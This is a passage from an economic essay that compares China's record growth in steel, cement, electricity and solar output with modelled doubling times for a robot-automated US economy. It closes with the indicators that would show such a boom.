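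Adding workers also cannot eliminate the time needed for curing and commissioning. Precast concrete needs about two weeks to harden, and the heat-resistant lining of a furnace has to cure before the furnace is lit. Commissioning, when engineers bring a new plant up to full output, then takes weeks or months. Binder assumes that robots and AI could cut commissioning time to about a third.

Finally, his fastest scenario removes all regulatory delay, including permits, which is a political assumption. Chinese officials came close to this for steel and coal power in the 2000s, when many projects went ahead without full approval. Few governments in rich countries would allow that for a coal station or an open-pit mine today.

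### The four records

The table compares China's doubling times with estimates for a first doubling in a fully automated United States, assuming a half-year building delay and at least half of output reinvested. The power estimate is Binder's. He gives no figures with delays for steel and cement, but the half-year delay adds about 1.7 years to the first doubling of utilities. If it adds as much to metals, which otherwise double in under a year, steel would double in under three years. Cement depends on construction, which is a little slower. The solar estimate is a judgement based on today's factories.

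| Industry | China, 2000 to 2015 | China's best run of several years | Robot economy, first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel output | 5.6 years | 3.6 years (2000 to 2007) | under 3 years |
| Cement output | 7.6 years | 5.9 years (2000 to 2007) | about 3 years |
| Electricity generation | 7.3 years | 5.1 years (2002 to 2007) | 4.1 to 4.3 years |
| Solar cell output | 1.1 years | 9 months (2005 to 2010) | 1 to 2 years |

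The next table compares the amounts added each year, using the upper estimates above and current American output of about 80 million tonnes of steel, 85 million tonnes of cement and 4,400 TWh of electricity. The last column shows the amounts China would add if it doubled its much larger industries at the same speed.

| Industry | China's yearly average, 2000 to 2015 | China's largest one-year gain in that period | United States, first doubling | China, same speed |
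|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes a year) | 45 | 72 to 83 | about 30 | about 350 |
| Cement (million tonnes a year) | 117 | about 240 | about 30 | about 570 |
| Electricity (TWh a year) | 291 | 547 | about 1,000 | about 2,300 |

A robot boom in the United States would increase steel and cement output much faster in percentage terms than China did, but add fewer tonnes a year. Electricity generation would grow only slightly faster than China's did, yet add more than three times as much a year as China's average. The results differ because the United States generates three times as much electricity as China did in 2000 but makes less steel.

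### Steel

A robot economy would probably beat China's steel record in its first doubling. Most of the gain would come from building faster and from investing output that now goes to household spending. Robots might also make older designs worthwhile again, such as the 1947 mill in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, which employs many more workers than a modern mill but needs less machinery for each tonne of steel.

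Iron ore supply would not stop the US from doubling its steel output. Making the extra 80 million tonnes of steel entirely from ore would take about 136 million tonnes more ore a year. To reach that level in 2.7 years, annual ore use would have to rise by about 50 million tonnes each year, slightly less than the yearly rise in China's ore imports during its boom. But American mills now make most of their steel from scrap, so they would need new furnaces to turn ore into iron.

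Doubling steel output that fast would be much harder for China or the world as a whole. To double Chinese output in 2.7 years, miners would have to raise annual ore supply by about 600 million tonnes every year, almost a quarter of what the world's steelmakers use now. Robot crews could dig pits and lay railways around the clock, but opening enough mines would probably take longer than building the steelworks. World steel output therefore seems unlikely to double in under four years until mining has had several years to expand.

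The forecast is also sensitive to the reinvestment rate. At 30% reinvestment, a half-year delay adds a further year to the first doubling of power. A similar effect on steel would bring its doubling time to between three and four years, close to China's in its best seven-year run.

### Cement

China's doubling time for cement is the easiest to beat. Its cement output never doubled in under five years during the buildout, and Binder's fastest-growing economy would spend about four times the share of its output on construction that the United States does now. Limestone is common, and Chinese cement plants took an average of 1.2 years to build. Robots would also lift the main limit on builders, working hours.

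Much of the extra cement could be made in existing kilns. China's annual output has fallen by about 780 million tonnes since 2014, roughly nine times annual US production. Some of the idle plants have closed permanently, and shipping cement is expensive, but a boom on the Pacific coast could use what remains. Growth from restarting kilns would be weak evidence of how fast robots build, so cement capacity is a better measure here than output.

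A robot economy might use less cement per dollar of construction than China did. China poured much of its cement into flats, roads and railways for people. Factories and solar farms also need concrete for foundations and floors, but probably less of it per dollar. This could lengthen the robot economy's cement doubling time by a year or two, but it would still be shorter than China's.

### Power

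A robot economy might not beat China's record for electricity in its first doubling. In Binder's central case, with a half-year delay and 50% of output reinvested, power doubles in 4.3 years. At its fastest, China doubled generation in 5.1 years and capacity in 4.9. The difference of seven to ten months is much smaller than the uncertainty in the model.

Less favourable assumptions remove the margin. If Americans reinvested only 30% of output, the first doubling would take 5.3 years. With a one-year delay, it would take 5.6 to 6.7 years. That delay matches plants that take two years to build, about as long as China took to build a large coal unit. It exaggerates the slowdown because it applies to all equipment, including robots and lorries that arrive within weeks. Even so, a robot economy that built power stations only as fast as Chinese crews did would probably take longer to double for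 the first time than China did at the pace of its best five years.

The forecast would be slower still if governments required clean power, because the first doubling would need far more equipment. The model uses American methods from 2017, when coal and gas supplied more than 60% of electricity. Solar panels in the United States produce the equivalent of roughly 1,700 hours a year at full power, so generating 4,400 TWh a year would take about 2,600 GW of panels. Installing these over 4.3 years would mean adding 600 GW a year, more than China's record total capacity additions in 2025. The United States added about 50 GW that year.

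There are two reasons to expect a faster first doubling in China. First, its mix of industries is already much closer to the fastest-growing mix, with large steel, machinery and construction sectors and factories for turbines, transformers and solar panels. Binder also expects somewhat faster growth there, though he says in a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* that he could not find reliable Chinese input-output data. Second, Chinese power stations ran at only about 36% of capacity on average in 2025. Most of the unused capacity is wind and solar, which cannot run on demand, but coal stations could run longer and power part of the first doubling without new construction.

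A robot economy would very probably beat China's record in power on its second doubling. Binder's estimates of how long that doubling would take range from under two years to a little over three, and even the slowest is much faster than China's best years. By then the economy would have the turbine plants, transformer factories and construction robots that it lacked at the start.

### Solar manufacturing

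No large industry could repeat the growth of China's solar industry between 2000 and 2015, with or without robots. Cell output rose almost 14,000-fold in those 15 years, which was possible only because it started from a tiny base. The same increase from the 620 GW of modules China made in 2025 would bring output to about 8.5 million GW a year, enough panels to cover about a quarter of the world's land annually.

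A fairer test is Chinese solar module output, which rose fourfold between 2020 and 2023 from a base of about 125 GW, doubling every 1.5 years. A robot economy might match that pace for one doubling, because China's existing factories could already make 1,100 GW of modules a year, almost twice what they made in 2025. Demand is the limit, but a country trying to double its electricity supply in four years would provide that demand if it allowed Chinese imports.

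A second doubling would need new factories. Module and cell plants take about a year to build and employ few people, so robots would save little time on them. The polysilicon plants that supply them take two to three years, and round-the-clock construction could shorten that. Robots would speed up installation more, because crews spend much of their time bolting frames and laying cables, which robots could do day and night. The panels would still need grid connections, which require transformers and permits.

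### Measuring a broken record

The table gives the yearly growth that an industry would have to sustain to beat China's best run from a comparable base.

| Series | Growth needed | Sustained for | Starting base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude steel output | over 21% a year | 7 years | over 100 million tonnes |
| Cement output | over 12% a year | 7 years | over 600 million tonnes |
| Electricity generation | over 15% a year | 5 years | over 1,500 TWh |
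| Solar module output | over 59% a year | 3 years | over 125 GW |

Countries publish all four series monthly or yearly, and electricity is the best indicator of the four. Every factory needs it, and grid operators meter it independently of the firms that use it. Observers should track generation in terawatt-hours rather than capacity in gigawatts. For steel and cement they should track capacity as well as output, since output recovering from a slump can look like a boom.

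Electricity would also be one of the last data series to show an industrial explosion. Binder expects the first signs in prices. Investors would outbid other buyers for machine tools and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive for a time. Idle factories would restart, and people might move into factory work while the boom lasted. A sharp rise in machinery prices while wages for office work fell would be a stronger signal than even a large number of humanoid robots.

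Robot orders give some early warning if observers look at where the robots go. American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that firms in the United States and Canada ordered 10,989 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 24.8% more than a year before. At that rate, orders would double every 3.1 years. A doubling time of under a year from a base of tens of thousands of machines doing productive work would be new, and so would a rise in the share of humanoids going to factories from 13% to more than half. Neither could continue for long unless output of precision reducers also rose.

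Construction times would test the forecasts most directly. Caofeidian's first furnace took 26 months, a large Chinese coal unit takes two to two and a half years, and the fastest car factory took eight months to reach trial production. If robot crews finished a steelworks or power station in half the time, the half-year delay in Binder's central case would look realistic. Observers would also need to record how many hours people worked on each site, because India could double its steel output quickly with human builders alone.
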